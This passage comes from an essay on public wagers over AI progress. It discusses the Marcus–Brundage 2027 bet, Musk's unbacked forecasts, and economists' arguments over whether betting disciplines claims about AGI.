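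Three weeks later, Musk said that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027 or, at the latest, 2028 (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*). He may have added the extra year because "all fields" is a broader claim than "anything digital". If he had accepted Marcus's bet, he would have had to say which claim and which date counted. Because he didn't accept it, he will owe nothing if both forecasts fail.

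Musk's reputation is still at risk, but Marcus complains that journalists rarely hold him accountable for failed forecasts. In his September 2026 post, he accuses most of the technology press of repeating Musk's forecasts without checking how the earlier ones turned out. He also thinks the forecasts raise the share prices of Musk's companies. If so, Musk could profit from a prediction for a year or more before anyone could show it was wrong. Marcus makes the same complaint about coverage of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis.

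Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts his own forecast. A million dollars would make no difference to him, and accepting would have given a persistent critic a lot of publicity. A post on Econlib objects to treating every refusal as fear or insincerity, and suggests that some people decline out of politeness or kindness. Caplan takes a harder line in Bet On It's *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, arguing that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. But two unanswered offers from the same person don't show that Musk refuses all bets.

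Others make strong forecasts without staking anything on them. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes David Patterson's claim that there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI, meaning AI that could do every job, by the end of 2026. Anyone who took that figure literally should be willing to bet a house to win a dollar. Most people who imagined making that bet would probably choose a less extreme number.

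Skeptics can also avoid being clearly proved wrong. The same collection quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is "still decades away or longer". Events could in principle prove Ng wrong at any time, but without an agreed test, people would just argue about whether an impressive new system could really do every such task.

Forecasters can also invite criticism without a wager. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Critics could earn money by making a good case, without waiting for the deadline or finding someone to bet against.

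### Do bets improve public argument?

Tabarrok thinks of a bet as a tax on careless claims. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he adds that the tax should reduce the number of such claims, because people who may have to bet will think more carefully before they speak.

The stakes common in AI bets are often too small to deter people from making bold claims they doubt. Alexander and Vitor, for example, bet $100. Suppose a commentator can earn $5,000 in new subscriptions by making a bold claim that she thinks has a 20% chance of being true. If she has to bet $100 on it at even odds, she expects to lose $60, so the claim is still very profitable. The stake would have to exceed about $8,300 before her expected loss outweighed the subscription income.

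Critics have made this complaint for years. A reader of another Caplan post, on Econlib (2016), called his wagers a pittance compared with his salary and thought professional gamblers would laugh at him for boasting about them. A reader of *The Silence of the Bets*, on Bet On It, doubted that a $1,000 bet from a well-paid academic was serious, given that entrepreneurs risk everything they own.

Their objection applies to Brundage in an unusual way, because although $20,000 is a lot of money for most people, he has promised to give it away even if he wins. A bet works as a tax on false claims only if being wrong costs more than being right, and Brundage pays the same amount either way. He was willing to pay for a public test, but most of the penalty for being wrong will have to come from his reputation.

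Defenders can reply that reputation is enough. A commenter on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias argues that pride matters more in these bets than the money, which is small next to the bettors' earnings. The AI bets support this to some extent. Yudkowsky and Christiano staked no money on the Mathematical Olympiad, yet Christiano wrote careful rules for when he should concede. But pride can also make a loser reluctant to admit defeat.

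The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, has a more basic objection. Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* attributes to him and Noah Smith the view that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". On this view, Musk's ownership of an AI company is better evidence of his expectations than a wager with Marcus would be. Caplan replies that if portfolios revealed beliefs, Cowen and Smith should be able to look at a stranger's investments and work out that person's opinions.

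Caplan has the stronger argument here for questions about AGI. Someone who owns shares in Nvidia may expect AGI in 2027, or may only expect companies to keep buying chips. Musk's company could make a fortune from AI that is useful but nowhere near superhuman. No ordinary investment pays out if AI can write a sound legal brief but can't write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, so a bet is one of the few ways to put money on that distinction.

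Cowen also worries that a duty to bet would discourage people from suggesting new ideas. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* on Bet On It, Caplan concedes that it would penalize thinking out loud, but only when the speaker refuses to back down after listeners offer constructive criticism. A researcher could still suggest that AGI will arrive next year, as long as she was willing to withdraw the idea.

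A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought pressure to bet would make people more conformist. An idea that is probably wrong can still be worth developing, but its author would usually lose an even-odds bet on it. The commenter accepted that people could negotiate better odds but thought they would rarely agree on them. AI bettors have sometimes agreed on such odds, as in the growth bet, where 4-to-1 odds let MacAskill's side back an outcome they could consider unlikely.

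Bettors may also start to want their side to win. In 2012 the public editor of The New York Times thought Nate Silver had been wrong to offer a bet on his election forecast. According to Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, Tabarrok replied that the newspaper should require such bets. It would bet part of a pundit's salary at the odds implied by the pundit's forecast, choosing the side at random and revealing it only after the election. The pundit would have a reason to be accurate but no reason to prefer either result.

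Brundage has no such protection. He thinks there should be brakes on AI progress, but strong brakes in 2027 would make him more likely to lose the bet. The donation pledge reduces this conflict by removing his personal financial interest, but he would still have a public prediction to defend.

Bets may be most useful before they are settled, when the two sides have to say exactly where they disagree. One reader of Caplan's 2017 post recalled that the economist Greg Mankiw had offered Paul Krugman a bet on their disagreement about economic recovery, and that Krugman did not respond. According to this reader, after events had favoured Mankiw, Krugman said he had objected only to Mankiw's reasoning, not his conclusion. If the two had agreed on terms, readers would have known this from the start.

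Brundage and Marcus gained something similar on a small scale when Litt's questions led them to narrow the proof task. Readers learned more precisely what Marcus was predicting without anyone having to lose money. Musk's critics and supporters have no comparable document for his 2027 forecast.

Cowen's position is milder than Caplan's replies might suggest. He has himself bet against Caplan, "mostly for fun". In Marginal Revolution's *Betting your views, follow-up* (2009), he points out that nobody bets on more than a small share of their opinions, and concludes that never betting is acceptable too. That is a reasonable rule for individuals, but it is less useful to a reader who wants to know which of two confident experts to believe.

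### Praise, mockery and changing the subject

Litt lost in about the best way possible. He conceded before he had to, explained his mistake and got a friendly interview in Be Giant. He said he would rather have won for financial reasons, but that scientifically it was "probably better that I lost", because he was excited to see the new mathematics.

His example is encouraging for future bettors, but it helped that he had lost only $750 and that the result was good news for his field. Someone conceding that AI was about to destroy their profession might be less cheerful, and someone whose failed prediction of doom had frightened thousands of readers might get less sympathy.

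In his "Bettor's Oath", Caplan promises not to shame people who lose to him, because he thinks they have more honour than those who talk loosely and never bet. Even so, he and Cowen kept arguing after Caplan won their bet on American unemployment (part of the exchange is in Econlib, 2016). Cowen pointed to weak wages and argued that Caplan should still question his belief that labour markets recover quickly. Caplan agreed that there were broader questions, but thought they should first acknowledge what they had learned about the narrow one. Cowen later complained that betting puts the winner in a "celebratory mindset" and makes the discussion worse.

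A loser who immediately raises a broader question may be avoiding the result, or may have noticed that the bet left out something important. One way to tell is to check whether they raised the question before they lost. If Brundage loses, the reader who said in December 2024 that Pulitzer-caliber books were too high a bar for AGI will deserve more attention than someone who first makes that objection in 2028.

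Marcus has attracted mockery without having to lose a bet. In September 2025 the list of markets beside *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* included one, at 14%, on whether AI would turn his legs into paperclips before he predicted AGI within two and a half years. Traders put the chance of AGI arriving before 2029 at 42%, but the chance of Marcus saying before 2030 that it had been achieved at only 19%, so they apparently thought he might deny it. But they also gave a 68% chance that at least half of his predictions for 2029 would prove accurate, so even people who enjoyed jokes about him took his forecasts seriously.

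Marcus writes scornfully about Musk's failed forecasts, and he has a strong case because Musk has repeatedly moved the date. It is fair to judge Brundage less harshly than Musk for a missed deadline because Brundage agreed to a test and a penalty in advance, but not merely because he is more polite.

### What the 2027 result would say about each side

If Brundage loses, he will have been wrong about something he was very confident about. It would also not be the first time he expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 2025 he expected AI capabilities that could cause billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths to arrive that year, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* scores as "likely false". Readers would have good reason to add a few years to his next forecast.

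They would have less reason to reject his views on policy, since he could be right that AI needs brakes even if it doesn't complete eight tasks until 2030. Losing because the judges found a screenplay slightly too dull would also be a much smaller mistake than losing because AI had made no progress since 2024.

A loss for Brundage would be even weaker evidence about other people who warn of AI risk, because many of them expected AGI later. *AI 2027* suggests a firm date in its title, but in November 2025 it added a note that 2027 had been only its most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely single year would be 2027, but the median would fall in 2029, and the chance of no AGI by the end of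 2027 would be 70%.

Kokotajlo and colleagues would probably lose some credibility anyway, since more people will remember the title than the note. That would be partly fair, because they chose the title, but it would be unfair for everyone who worries about AI to lose credibility too. Marcus himself worries that AI will advance faster than work on aligning it with human values, so his win would not be a defeat for people who share that concern.

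A person can support precautions without expecting a disaster, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would be foolish to bet on one at even odds, but could still sensibly support costly safety rules. This counts against the argument, made by a commenter on Caplan's 2016 post, that people who won't risk a little of their own money on a claim shouldn't use it to restrict other people's freedom.

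If Marcus wins, he will deserve credit for a public prediction that many people working on AI thought was wrong, though how much credit will depend partly on what else has happened by then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

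Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AI has advanced faster than he expected. Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem already makes his 2022 prediction about mathematical proofs look wrong. If AI has passed seven tasks by the end of 2027 and falls just short on the other three, he will have been right about the total and won $20,000 for a charity, but he will have to explain why he expected some of the seven to take much longer.

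Neither outcome would settle Marcus's wider argument. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says that AGI needs several further breakthroughs, including better models of the world and better reasoning about time and space, and that these will take at least a decade. A win at the end of 2027 would be consistent with this forecast, but also with AGI arriving in 2029.

A loss would make Marcus's ten-year estimate very hard to defend, but he might keep the rest of his argument. He also says in the interview that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules, to systems such as Claude Code while claiming in public that scale alone would be enough. If such a system completed eight tasks, he could say he was wrong about the date but right about the method. Brundage would have no reason to dispute the claim about method, because their bet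 covers only what AI can do by the end of 2027, not how it does it.
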